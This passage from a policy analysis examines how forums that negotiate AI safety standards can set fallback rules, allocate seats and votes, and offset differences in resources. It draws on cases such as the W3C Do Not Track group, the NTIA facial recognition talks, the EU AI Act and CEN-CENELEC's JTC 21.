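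By June 2013 the group had held 10 meetings and 78 conference calls and exchanged 7,148 emails, according to a message from Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student and one of the group's most active privacy advocates. AdExchanger's *Privacy Advocates Reach For Cyanide Pill On 'Do Not Track' Process* printed the message in full. The deadline for a complete draft had moved four times, from January 2012 to July 2013. Mayer proposed that the group either meet the July deadline or disband. David Singer of Apple replied that there was no impasse, and that it was mainly up to the chairs to say whether there was one.

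In July the co-chairs decided to keep working from their own June draft instead of the advertisers' proposal. Hardly anyone liked that draft. Consumer Watchdog said it still needed significant improvements, while a Yahoo representative called its definition of tracking "overly broad and difficult to interpret". At least 23 contested issues were still open.

Mayer resigned on 30 July. In his resignation letter, which fellow privacy advocate Chester (2013) quoted in a reply, Mayer complained that nobody knew how much agreement counted as consensus, when the chairs could settle a dispute themselves, or how to appeal. The Digital Advertising Alliance left on 17 September. Its managing director, Mastria (2013), wrote that after two years the group had not defined "tracking" or the harm it was trying to prevent, and that the Alliance would convene its own forum. Mastria approvingly quoted Mayer's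 complaints about procedure, although the two men wanted nearly opposite results.

Peter Swire, the law professor whom Mastria blamed for the July decision, had by then stepped down as co-chair. In a reply the same day, Swire (2013) pointed out that the co-chairs had given about 40 pages of reasons, and that consumer advocates had complained that too much time went to the Alliance's proposals. Swire thought that the two wings were too far apart, and that people who lose on substance "often blame the procedure".

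The group kept going, and some of the Alliance's own member associations stayed in it, according to Next TV's *DAA Exits W3C Do Not Track Working Group*. The group's final text, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, eds., 2019), defined tracking as collecting data about a user's activity across distinct contexts and keeping, using or sharing it outside the context where the activity took place. But the text didn't set requirements for what a company had to do when a user objected, leaving those to separate "compliance regimes", one of which was still unfinished.

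By 2018, all the major browsers could send the Do Not Track signal (W3C, *Do Not Track and the GDPR*, 2018). The W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019 because, according to the final text, too few had deployed the full specification and there was no sign that browser makers, advertisers or anyone else planned to.

The lack of a fallback explains how the negotiations ended better than how they began. Advertisers could keep tracking people whether or not the group finished its work, and the Alliance already had an opt-out programme. In 2013, AdExchanger reported a general view that failure would make "blunt legislation" more likely, which should have pushed advertisers to settle. Congress passed no such law, so advertisers were probably right to discount the threat.

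Some critics had an alternative too. Mayer had written a proposal for Firefox to block third-party tracking cookies by default, and was "increasingly optimistic" that browser makers would give people the choices they wanted. This resembles the last row of the table, where each side expects to do better elsewhere.

Other causes mattered in 2013. The lack of settled decision rules would have hurt the group under any fallback. Mastria also argued that the W3C was built to reach consensus on technology rather than public policy, a fair point given that the group was asked to decide how much privacy people should have. The industry was also divided. Alan Chapell, a consultant to advertising companies, feared that the draft favoured large firms that dealt directly with consumers, such as Google and Apple, over the rest. Clearer rules might have produced a finished text, but they would not have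 given advertisers a reason to follow it. The agreed definition of tracking had little effect for the same reason.

### The facial recognition talks, 2014 to 2016

In December 2013, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, set out to broker a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct" for companies that use facial recognition. The aim was to apply the Obama administration's proposed privacy principles to this technology, according to NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*. Talks began in February 2014.

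By the end of that year the participants had not settled whether a company should need a person's permission before identifying them (opt-in) or could identify them until they objected (opt-out). When they took this up on 11 June 2015, the privacy groups first proposed opt-in as a general rule with exceptions. Industry representatives would not agree, so the groups offered a narrower version, which also failed, according to Next TV's *Consumer Groups Opt Out of Facial Recognition Talks*.

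On 16 June all nine of the active privacy and consumer groups withdrew. In a joint statement published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015), they said that, at a "base minimum", people should be able to walk down a public street without companies they had never heard of tracking them and identifying them by name. The groups said they could not get agreement even on that. EFF noted that Illinois, Texas and Europe already required commercial systems to be opt-in, as the groups wanted.

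If Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown's Center on Privacy & Technology was right, the refusal came mainly from trade associations. In CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*, he said that most leading companies already used facial recognition only when customers opted in, but that their associations had taken a less protective position than the companies. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, an e-commerce trade group, was more hopeful about the talks. He said that participants had made a lot of progress and that any standard would limit business to some extent.

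The NTIA continued with the remaining participants. A year later, Szabo and a representative of the biometrics industry presented the final draft, and on 15 June 2016 the group agreed on it and ended the process.

NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use* contains no rule requiring consent. It says that companies "should" protect the data with reasonable safeguards, but they are only "encouraged" to do nearly everything else, such as considering whether enrolment is voluntary and letting people control the sharing of their data with outside parties that do not already have it. It excludes security uses, such as catching shoplifters. The project was meant to produce an enforceable code, but it ended with general guidelines that left implementation to each company.

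The Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) objected that the recommendations do not encourage companies to let people review, correct or delete their data, only to disclose this option if they already offer it.

Companies had little reason to agree in these privacy talks, largely because no fallback rule would apply if the talks failed. Grant (2015), in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, said for the Consumer Federation that there was "no incentive for companies to agree to anything" that might restrict their business. Kaminski (2016), in *When the Default Is No Penalty*, explained this with the idea of a penalty default, a rule that applies when parties fail to agree and is unpleasant enough to make them negotiate. The talks had no such rule because there was little federal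 privacy law or enforcement behind them. Kaminski added that companies might see the talks themselves as the penalty. Signing an enforceable code would bring a company new obligations, while letting the talks fail usually would not.

However, the same agency had earlier produced a code on privacy notices in mobile apps, with no stronger threat behind it, and some companies adopted it. Two privacy groups refused to endorse that code, and Grant thought its notices could mislead people. So talks without a fallback can produce a code, though perhaps only one that requires little.

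Bedoya's remark about trade associations also complicates the picture. If the largest companies already asked permission, an opt-in rule would have changed little for them, so a weak fallback cannot fully explain why their side refused it. An association has to keep its most reluctant members happy, and it may also fear setting a precedent. This is a reason to include developers themselves in AI talks, or at least to ask each one privately whether it shares its association's position.

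The critics' departure did not stop the text from being published either. Bedoya had said that without consumer groups the process would be an "industry" one, yet the result still appeared on a government website under the heading of a multistakeholder process. A convener can prevent this with a mandate that bars the forum from publishing a text as its own if every member of an interest category has left. The rule needs a safeguard so that no category can veto a text by walking out. For instance, the remaining members could send their draft to the adopting body with the leavers' objections, without calling it a consensus.

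### The fallbacks in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets a stronger default, because its duties apply whether or not anyone agrees on the details. Without a code of practice, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models would still have to evaluate those models and reduce the risks, though with less guidance on how to do so. Meta refused to sign the code but has the same legal duties as the companies that signed.

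The Act also has two fallbacks for the missing details. The descriptions below follow the text adopted in 2024. The EU amended the Act in mid-2026, so a convener who plans to use either fallback should first check the consolidated version.

- **Common rules (Article 56).** The code was due by 2 May 2025. If it could not be finalised by 2 August 2025, or if the Commission's AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could write common rules itself through an implementing act, a binding measure that a committee of member states can block.
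- **Common specifications (Article 41).** The Commission can write technical specifications if it has requested a harmonised standard and the standards organisations refuse the request, miss the deadline, or deliver something that does not meet the request or does too little for fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard already cited in the Official Journal or expected there within a reasonable time. A company that follows the specifications is presumed to comply with the law. One that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

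The code missed its first deadline. The AI Office and the member states' AI Board published their assessment of the final version on 1 August 2025, according to *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025). From the next day, the Commission could have written common rules itself if the code had still been late. The timing suggests that this second deadline had some effect, but doesn't prove it, because the duties on developers also began to apply on 2 August and companies wanted guidance by then.

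The Commission's power to write common rules applies when a code is late or inadequate, but not when an important developer declines to sign an adequate code. In that case the Commission could, as of August 2025, use its separate power to give the code general validity, though Marcelin and Apraxine explain that member states' experts could reject this by a qualified majority.

Harmonised standards for high-risk systems have gone less well. The Commission originally wanted them by the end of April 2025, but they were so late that the European standards organisations shortened their voting procedure to catch up. Lawmakers also postponed the legal duties, most of which had been due to start in August 2026. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the duties now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

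There was a sensible reason for the postponement, since companies would otherwise have had to comply without knowing how authorities would interpret some very general requirements. There is no good evidence that developers slowed the committees on purpose. But the postponement creates a bad incentive. If a late standard delays the duty, a developer that dislikes the duty gains from every month of delay. Under Article 41, delay is supposed to lead instead to a text that the developer did not write.

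### How a fallback can fail

A fallback influences the parties only if they believe it will be used. Under both Articles the Commission "may" act, so a developer has to guess whether it will. Marcelin and Apraxine describe how EU priorities shifted towards cutting red tape after the Act was adopted, and how companies called for a pause. The Commission replied in July 2025 that the legal deadlines would stand, but less than a year later lawmakers had agreed to move those for high-risk systems. Developers will presumably be less inclined to believe the next deadline.

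The authority's threat to impose a fallback is more believable if it drafts the text before the talks begin and makes it take effect automatically if they fail. The parties then also know what they are comparing an agreement with.

A fallback that is certain to take effect can still be too mild. If failure to agree were sure to bring a five-day wait, the developer would lose 2.5 units, so it would have no reason to accept a 20-day wait and lose 10. A fallback that only requires companies to publish a policy of their own choosing is too mild for the same reason.

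Making the fallback harsher does not always help. Suppose the convener doubles the threatened burden on the developer from 30 units to 60, but the added severity cuts the rule's chance of passing from 40% to 10%. The developer's expected burden drops from 12 to 6, and it goes back to stalling. If the harsh rule remains likely to pass, critics may stall instead. And if it takes effect, everyone is bound by a rule the convener designed to be unpleasant, which may be unworkable for a small developer and may not make anyone safer.

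A moderate and certain fallback avoids much of this. Suppose a public authority announces that a 15-day wait will apply from a fixed date unless the forum agrees on something else. The two sides no longer have different guesses about a future law. Neither can do better than 15 days by holding out, so they have reason to agree only on terms both prefer, such as ten days with full access to the model instead of 15 with limited access.

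The drawback is that whoever picks the 15 days has decided much of the outcome. The convener should therefore publish the proposed fallback and take comments from both sides before the talks start. Only a body with legal power can impose a fallback on developers who refuse it. A company-founded forum could ask its members to sign the fallback as a contract at the start, which would bind only those members.

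### How deadlines help and hurt

A fallback needs a date on which it takes effect, because otherwise talks can go on indefinitely without officially failing. A date also pushes people to make the concessions they have been saving for the end.

The W3C group's experience shows that a deadline achieves little by itself. The group's June 2013 minutes recorded that it would have to decide affirmatively to continue past 31 July. According to Mayer's resignation letter, the chairs then "unilaterally swept aside the deadline". Few members were probably surprised after four earlier postponements, and the advertisers would have faced no consequences if the chairs had enforced the deadline.

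Deadlines can also hurt the weaker side. When a forum leaves the difficult clauses to the last fortnight, a critic with two employees can't review each new version as quickly as a developer with a large legal team. A party that prefers the fallback can stall until the deadline passes. A rushed text may also contain mistakes that the forum would have caught in another month, so a rule against any extension would be too rigid.

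A convener can allow one extension of fixed length, give public reasons for it, and have the fallback apply while the talks continue. Developers would then wait 15 days before each release during the extra months, and would gain nothing by prolonging the talks. Critics would already have some protection, so they could more easily use the extra time to examine the evidence.

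## Allocating seats and votes

Even with a good fallback, one side can get the text it wants if it has enough votes. A convener can let anyone join and vote, limit how many seats each interest category may hold, or put the categories into separate chambers that must each approve the text.

### Open membership

Open membership is easy to defend in public because the forum turns nobody away. But it gives the most votes to whoever can bring the most people, as American steel companies showed in 1980.

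The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with tens of thousands of members, publishes the National Electrical Code, which many US states and cities adopt into law. In 1980 a maker of plastic conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through buildings, asked the association to approve its product. An expert panel agreed, and the proposal went to the annual meeting, where a simple majority of the members present could accept or reject it.

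The US Supreme Court recounted in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) how Allied, the largest American producer of steel conduit, and other steel interests packed the meeting. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit, and spent over $100,000 on their fees and attendance. Allied brought 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote, and none of the recruits spoke to explain their opposition. The proposal to allow plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. Without the recruits' votes, it would have won by 390 to 164.

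The plastic maker appealed to the association's board, which found that the steel companies had circumvented the rules without breaking them. Allied's lawyer later made a similar point to the US Supreme Court, quoting the association's statement that interested members could choose representatives and tell them how to vote.

A jury nevertheless found Allied liable under the Sherman Act and awarded $3.8 million in damages, before tripling. It also found that Allied had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. That belief had some scientific basis, since burning plastic conduit might release toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. People who sincerely care about safety can still subvert a vote, and a safety group with thousands of supporters could pack an AI forum as easily as a developer could.

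Allied argued to the Supreme Court that, because so many governments adopt the code, it should have the immunity from antitrust law that companies have when they lobby a legislature. The Court rejected this argument because some of the people who decide on the code have a financial interest in keeping competitors out. It did not say in general when recruiting voters is illegal, but it held that obeying an association's rules is not enough to make such conduct lawful.

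A forum with open membership can partly protect itself by closing its list of voters before it publishes a draft and giving each corporate group one vote. Under these rules, the steel companies could still have recruited friendly outside firms, so a convener also needs to know what interest each voter represents.

### Sorting participants into categories

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write American National Standards. Its Essential Requirements (ANSI, 2025) set the minimum procedures for these organisations. They had until 9 March 2026 to confirm that they comply with the current edition, and ANSI (2026) warned that missing the deadline could put their accreditation at risk.

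Each organisation must consider at least three interest categories: producers, users and "general interest", which is only for people whose interests no other category covers. It should add others, such as consumers, labour, insurers, regulators, testing laboratories or the directly affected public, where appropriate. One ANSI notice for a standard on repairing medical devices lists industry, regulatory, users and general interest.

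ANSI forbids organisations from creating categories to avoid its balance requirements. An AI forum could avoid them by listing large developers, small developers and cloud companies separately and giving each a full share of the seats. But small developers sometimes have a different stake, particularly when a rule is expensive to follow. The convener can ask in its early interviews how the main proposals would affect each group. If large and small developers have the same reasons to oppose the 20-day clause, they belong in one category for that negotiation.

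"User" is an awkward category for AI. A bank that buys a model wants it to be safe but may also want the next version quickly. A person whose loan application the bank's system rejects never chose to use it. If a forum fills its user seats with business customers, that person's interest is still unrepresented, so ANSI's suggestion of a separate category for the affected public is useful.

Auditors have mixed interests too. The 20-day clause would bring them work, but they also depend on developers to hire them.

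### Placing consultants and company-funded academics

ANSI normally classifies consultants by the interests of their employer or of the sponsor they represent. A sponsor is an organisation that pays specifically for someone to take part in the standards work. If a developer pays a consultant to attend, the consultant belongs with the developers, regardless of the affiliation the consultant lists.

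Academics are often harder to categorise. Suppose a developer provides 40% of a professor's laboratory budget, but the university pays for the professor to attend the forum. The developer is not a sponsor in ANSI's sense, but members must also disclose other funding so that the organisation can decide whether it affects their category. ANSI doesn't set a percentage at which funding affects a member's category.

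An AI forum should set its funding threshold, as a percentage, before it knows whom the rule will affect, and apply the same figure to academics and charities that depend on a funder with a position on AI risk. If the threshold is very low, the forum may run out of neutral experts, because many researchers who evaluate models need computing credits or special access from developers. Researchers should declare those benefits too. A professor who moves into the developers' category loses a neutral vote but can still speak and submit evidence.

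ANSI requires organisations to tell interested parties, on request, the name, affiliation and interest category of each member of the voting body. Organisations must also name any sponsor of a member who serves as an individual. An AI forum would do better to publish the list, since few outsiders will know to ask for it.

### The one-third limit

ANSI requires balance and forbids dominance by any interest category, company or person. Under its "historical" criteria for balance, no category can make up more than one-third of the members of a body that deals with safety standards, or a majority on a body that deals with other standards.

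An organisation that exceeds the limit must try to recruit people from the missing categories, unless ANSI has approved a different formula for balance, but the Essential Requirements do not require it to stop work until it finds them. It has to test for dominance only if an affected party claims in writing that someone dominated the process, so a critic's informal complaint about the number of company employees at a meeting does not trigger the test.

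One-third is a sensible figure for a body that decides by a two-thirds vote, which ANSI gives as an example of a rule for showing consensus. Suppose a forum has 30 members and votes on the 20-day clause. If 12 are developers who all oppose it and the other 18 support it, the clause gets 60% and fails. If only ten are developers, they can't block it by themselves, because the other 20 members are exactly two-thirds of the forum and can pass it.

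That protection is lost if just one of the 20 supporters abstains or stays away. In ANSI's example, abstentions don't count towards the two-thirds, so the clause would get 19 votes out of 29, or 65.5%, and fail. A critic who can't afford to attend therefore helps the developers as much as one who abstains. The forum can let absent members vote before or after the meeting, which ANSI requires when a body takes recorded votes at meetings. It can also cap the developers at nine seats rather than ten, so that one or two missing supporters don't change the result.

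The cap does not prevent alliances between categories. Suppose the 30 members are 12 developers, six business customers, four auditors and eight people from civil society and universities. After the 20-day clause fails, a developer proposes a five-day wait. The customers agree because they want new models sooner, and the auditors agree because they need the developers' business. The five-day clause passes by 22 votes to eight, with 73% in favor, although every civil society and academic member opposes it.

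If the forum applies the one-third limit and gives two of the developers' seats to civil society, the five-day clause still passes, by 20 votes to ten. The customers and auditors now decide the outcome, since either version will pass if they support it. Developers and critics would both have reason to seek their support, and a developer that is also a supplier or client has more to offer. To stop the five-day clause under a two-thirds rule, the critics would need 11 of the 30 seats, with no more than one member absent, and 11 seats would put them over the one-third limit.

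### Separate chambers

A chamber rule requires a majority within each group, instead of or as well as an overall majority. The same forum might be divided into chambers of 12 developers, ten customers and auditors, and eight civil society and academic members. The civil society and academic chamber can now block the five-day clause, but the developers can also block the 20-day clause, which 18 of the 30 members support.

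| Rule | 20-day clause, opposed by the developers | Five-day clause, opposed by civil society and academics |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of 30 members, 12 of them developers | Fails with 60% | Passes with 73% |
| The same, with ten developers and two more critics | Passes with 67% | Passes with 67% |
| Majority in each of three chambers | Fails; the developers block it | Fails; the critics block it |

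Separate chambers for developers and critics protect each side from being outvoted, but they make deadlock more likely. When the chambers deadlock, the fallback takes effect. If there is no fallback, critics gain little by vetoing a weak rule, because the result is no rule at all.

A few members can also hold a veto. Five of the eight critics, a sixth of the whole forum, could block anything, as could seven of the 12 developers. How members are classified therefore matters more than it would under a simple cap. If four of the eight critics were academics whom developers had funded, the critics' chamber might no longer have a majority against the five-day clause.

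### How chambers have worked in forestry

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which sets standards for forest management and licenses a label for wood and paper, has environmental, social and economic chambers. Each chamber has a third of the vote at the General Assembly, FSC's highest decision-making body. Half of each chamber's vote belongs to members from the Global North and half to members from the Global South. Within each half, organisations hold 90% of the vote and individuals 10%, according to FSC's *Governance*. The organisations in the southern half of the environmental chamber, for example, together have 15% of the total vote, however many there are.

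Giving each chamber a fixed share of the vote would have frustrated the steel companies' recruiting. If 200 more timber companies joined FSC, the economic chamber would still have a third of the vote, and each company in it would have a smaller share. Fixed shares give less protection within a chamber, where a large company could still bring in allies to outvote small ones. The north-south division helps here only if those allies are all in the same half.

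FSC presents the system as a way to prevent any single interest from dominating, but it has also allowed one chamber to block proposals that most of the membership supported. Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting* analysed votes at the 2022 General Assembly in Bali, where motions needed the support of all three chambers. A proposal to make wood tracing mandatory, meant to stop companies passing off uncertified timber as certified, won 74% of the total vote. It failed because the economic chamber voted against it by 54% to 46%.

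A proposal that companies advertising an FSC trading certificate should handle some FSC-certified wood had 69% support overall, but the economic chamber blocked it too. A motion to change the culture at FSC's headquarters got 52% and failed in the same chamber.

Earthsight is a campaign group that investigates illegal logging and has long pressed FSC for reform, so it chose the motions that mattered to its own campaign. Its article also reports two votes that complicate the picture of industry control. The environmental and social chambers blocked a proposal, backed by 73% of industry members, that would have let FSC expel members for denigrating it. The assembly also moved the cut-off date for converting natural forest to plantations from 1994 to 2020, which the pulp and paper industry had wanted for years, but that motion won a large majority in all three chambers, including 90% of the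 environmental chamber.

The chambers therefore favoured whichever group was content with an existing rule, which wasn't always industry, because they made it hard for anyone to change the rule over another group's objections. In a new AI forum, the developers would usually be the group content with the status quo, since few rules exist yet.

A convener could weaken the veto by letting a chamber block a text only if three-quarters of its members vote against it. This would mainly prevent a divided chamber from using its veto. In the three FSC votes that Earthsight criticised, the opposition within the economic chamber was 71%, 54% and 74%. All three motions would have passed under this rule if an overall majority were otherwise enough and members had voted the same way. They might not have, because a chamber that needs more votes to block a proposal will organise harder to get them. The rule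 also wouldn't help with the 20-day clause, which all 12 developers oppose.

### Six categories in ISO 26000

For its guidance on social responsibility, ISO 26000 (2010), ISO balanced the drafting group rather than the vote. It asked each national standards body to nominate up to six experts, ideally one from each of these categories:

- industry
- government
- labour
- consumers
- non-governmental organisations
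- service, support, research and others

The group grew to about 450 experts from 99 countries. Brazil and Sweden chaired it together, so developing and developed countries shared the leadership. One category combined academics with consultants, so a delegation could fill its "research" seat with someone who advised companies for a living.

The categories had seats in the drafting group but no votes on the final text. ISO's national members voted 66 to five in favour, with 11 abstaining. India and the United States voted against. A trade union expert could influence the wording for years but still depended on the national body to vote for it.

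ISO 26000 got broad support across very different interests, which is some evidence that balanced drafting can work. But drafting it was easier than drafting an AI safety standard, because ISO had decided beforehand that the document would contain only guidance and that nobody would certify companies against it. A company could accept a sentence it disliked because no auditor would check whether it complied. Members of the same six categories would have much more to fight about if they were negotiating a binding 20-day wait.

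Labour's influence also came from an agreement that ISO had signed with the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, to keep the text consistent with international labour standards. This gave unions protection beyond that provided by their seats. An AI forum could similarly state in its mandate that the text may not fall below existing law.

### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC's Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) is writing the harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act. There is no public list of its members' employers. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to reconstruct one in *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025.

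The group searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 on their profiles. It added others whom colleagues had described in posts as members, and a few whom it found through conference biographies and similar pages. This produced 143 names:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
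| Others, without a breakdown in the report's text | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the listed members. Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that the list was incomplete and that it couldn't confirm every person's membership, but saw no reason to suspect bias in who reported being a member. That seems optimistic, because a consultant looking for clients has more reason than a civil servant to advertise a seat on the committee.

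The published replies to the count came from the European Commission rather than from CEN and CENELEC. In the Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials said that they did not speak for the standards bodies, that more than 200 experts had registered, and that no official breakdown existed. They accepted that industry was still the majority, but called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. They added that far more civil society experts were taking part than in standards work for other product-safety laws.

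The standards bodies have defended their process in more general terms. In October 2025 they set up a small group to finish the delayed drafts faster. CEN and CENELEC (2025) said that this would preserve the "open and participatory nature" of the work, because the public enquiry on each draft would remain open to all stakeholders. This explains who may comment on the drafts but doesn't address who holds a majority on the committee.

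Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman asked the Commission how many JTC 21 members came from each kind of organisation. The Commission replied in February 2026 that it still had no official statistics, but that a task group within JTC 21 had sent its experts a questionnaire in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

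Much of the apparent contradiction between this and the earlier count could come from how each side treated consultants. If the 24 consultants on Corporate Europe Observatory's list count as independents, companies make up only 38% of the names and everyone else makes up the majority. In its answer on the numbers, the Commission did not define "independents" or say how many experts had replied, so the answer doesn't show whether this explanation is right. The committee may also have changed between the two counts.

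In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman listed the committee's composition among the concerns that still needed discussion. The Ombudsman also asked for a meeting on whether the Commission could require more transparency from the standards bodies.

Small businesses are also hard to classify. EU law groups them with consumers, workers and the environment as interests that need help to be represented in standards work. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European trade union federation ETUC, lists the small-business organisation SBS under civil society in its report on the November 2025 plenary. A small AI company may therefore be counted as civil society in one tally and as industry in another.

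### What seat counts can and cannot show

A count shows whether a category is missing or has enough votes to block a text, but only if the forum counts the people who vote. On JTC 21, the four organisations that EU law recognises for the interests just mentioned can speak in the working groups but have no vote on the standards. National delegations cast the votes, and each follows a position agreed in a committee in its own country.

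The membership of those national committees is therefore more informative than the 143 names. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) put the corporate share at 56% in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. These figures are better evidence because they come from membership lists rather than LinkedIn, but they cover only three countries.

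Even an accurate count can treat people as independent when they are not. A multinational can join national bodies in several countries where it has offices. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory of seeing people from seven countries make very similar points, then realising that they all had the same line manager. A count by country would record seven separate views. The consumer advocate Camille Dornier described a milder case, in which a company's expert defended a comment by a colleague in another country's delegation.

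The allocation of seats is also a poor guide to who does the work. An official active in one national AI committee estimated that about 20 people followed the subject and at most five wrote the standards. Microsoft employees regularly led three national delegations. Delegation leaders can't depart from the agreed national position, but they have had more chance than most to shape it.

Small groups can gain influence in this way too. SBS leads the JTC 21 working group on risk management and quality management, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. SaferAI, a non-profit, had people at the November plenary as members of national delegations, so a count of civil society organisations could easily miss them. People who hold 9% of the seats may have more than 9% of the influence if they are well organised and turn up, but they may also have much less.

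The Commission is right that a technical standard needs people who build the technology. That is a good reason to give developers plenty of opportunity to speak, but a weaker reason to give them most of the votes. An engineer can explain why a 20-day evaluation would fail without voting on whether to require it. Developers can fairly reply that companies may ignore a voluntary standard if they had little say in it. Capping developers at a third of the votes gives them substantial influence but no veto, at least when everyone attends.

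A convener should publish each voter's employer, funders and category, and the result of each formal vote by category. If a company has staff in several delegations, the list should group those staff under a single entry for the company. In the invented forum, the overall result of 22 to eight looks like broad agreement. The breakdown would show that nobody from civil society or the universities voted for the five-day wait, and anyone deciding whether to adopt the text could ask why.

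## Reducing differences in money, time and information

Equal seats are of little use to people who have no time to participate. JTC 21 has more than 300 experts in five working groups, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, but one member estimated that only about 15 people were active across all the groups.

### Unpaid hours and salaried teams

Gornet's (2025) doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, reports that estimate and some of the most detailed evidence on how the committee's members work. Gornet joined the French standards body, attended JTC 21 meetings and, with the sociologist Hélène Herman, interviewed 16 of the committee's experts between April and October 2024. The experts came from large technology companies, small firms, universities, consumer groups and public authorities. *A peek into European standards making for AI* (Gornet and Herman,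 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that experts of every kind agreed that the process was hard to understand and that too few people did the work.

One interviewee, who runs a small firm, spent 300 hours a year on a single working group. Another, who tried to follow nearly everything in JTC 21 and its international counterpart, had up to 11 hours of meetings a week and sometimes joined two meetings at once on two computers.

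Standards organisations don't pay experts for this work. Company employees usually do it as part of their jobs, often with colleagues to share the reading, and some large companies have a chief standardisation officer who sets objectives for the whole team. University researchers have to fit it around teaching and publishing, and get little academic credit because standards don't name their authors. Some told Gornet they were putting their careers at risk.

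Salaried participants can also delay negotiations more easily than volunteers, because their employers pay for the time, while volunteers give up their evenings. One interviewee described how a participant can spend three hours objecting to a single paragraph, until the other experts get fed up and leave.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) described similar problems when JTC 21 had barely begun. The institute, a British research body, interviewed seven people in spring 2022 and held a workshop with 25 participants. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represented the trade union federation ETUC, said each standard took two to ten hours a month, and one in a new field such as AI could take close to five years. Participants had to attend continuously. Some national consumer groups had lost their good standing by missing meetings, and their national standards bodies then disregarded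 their contributions.

Both studies are small, and most of the JTC 21 experts the institute approached declined to talk. The studies can show how the barriers work but not how many people each one keeps out.

The effect on the text is also hard to measure. Saint-Aubin commented on a 60-page standard and found ETUC's suggestions in one footnote. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work, contributed to another standard for six years and changed one line. Such small changes don't necessarily show exclusion. David Filip, who worked for Huawei's Irish research centre, told the Ada Lovelace Institute that even industry experts were "lucky" if one to three of their lines remained after editing.

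### The yearly cost of following three working groups

A rough estimate shows how much the same task asks of different participants. It uses the small-firm expert's 300 hours per group and treats a full-time year as 1,600 hours. The other figures are assumptions:

- An hour of an independent expert's time is worth €60. An hour of a company specialist's time costs €100, including overheads.
- Everyone who attends travels to two meetings a year, at €1,500 each.
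- The volunteer pays €1,000 in fees, and the company pays €6,000 to join several national bodies.
- The company sends one specialist to each group. A manager spends 400 hours coordinating them, and lawyers spend 200 hours checking drafts.

| | One volunteer | Company team |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in the groups | 900 | 900 |
| Coordination and legal checks | None | 600 |
| Value of the time | €54,000 | €150,000 |
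| Travel | €3,000 | €9,000 |
| Fees | €1,000 | €6,000 |
| Total | €58,000 | €165,000 |

The company spends nearly three times as much but is affected far less. For a developer with 1,000 employees, 1,500 hours is about 0.1% of total working time. For a critic with two employees, 900 hours is 28%, and for an AI start-up with ten, it is nearly 6%.

The volunteer's figure may be too high for someone who only comments on drafts. At Saint-Aubin's busiest rate of ten hours a month, following one standard in each of the three groups would take 360 hours a year, worth €21,600. But this covers only one standard per group, and in busy periods a JTC 21 group can meet every week for two to four hours. Meetings of three such groups would take 6 to 12 hours a week, not counting time spent reading documents.

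When groups meet in parallel, a lone volunteer can't speak in two meetings at once, even with funding. The convener can forbid overlapping meetings and limit how many groups may make decisions in the same week. Critics can also divide the work. If eight critics each followed all three groups, their time would cost €464,000 a year. If two critics sat in each group and the others relied on their notes, it would cost €108,000, but the others would have to trust the critics who attended.

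### Fees, travel and vocabulary

Fees are probably a smaller barrier than time. Academics and small businesses are exempt from the national fees that Gornet describes, though some had trouble obtaining the exemption. Travel is a greater barrier, because plenary meetings take place in many countries. *Generative AI and international standardization* also describes participants who struggle to cover travel expenses. An EU-funded programme, StandICT, gives grants to standards experts, but some of Gornet's interviewees found the money insufficient and unreliable. They had to reapply each time, and the programme often turned down even well-established experts.

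Newcomers then have to learn the slightly different vocabularies of ISO, the IEC, their joint committee and CEN-CENELEC, and find their way through hundreds of poorly sorted documents on the online platform. An expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents. CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal who else attended a meeting, which makes it harder to find allies or advice.

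Long-standing industry experts told Gornet that the procedures had matured over many years and that others caused trouble by not respecting them. A consistent style does help auditors tell a requirement from a recommendation, but a critic can make a sound objection without mastering that style. The forum can accept objections in ordinary language and have an editor put the agreed change into the proper form.

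Participants may have to pay to read the standards that a draft refers to. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing four harmonised standards that two non-profits had requested. The Commission then offered read-only access on request, and ISO and the IEC sued the Commission that December to protect their international standards. An AI forum should buy copies for its participants.

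### Influence before a draft exists

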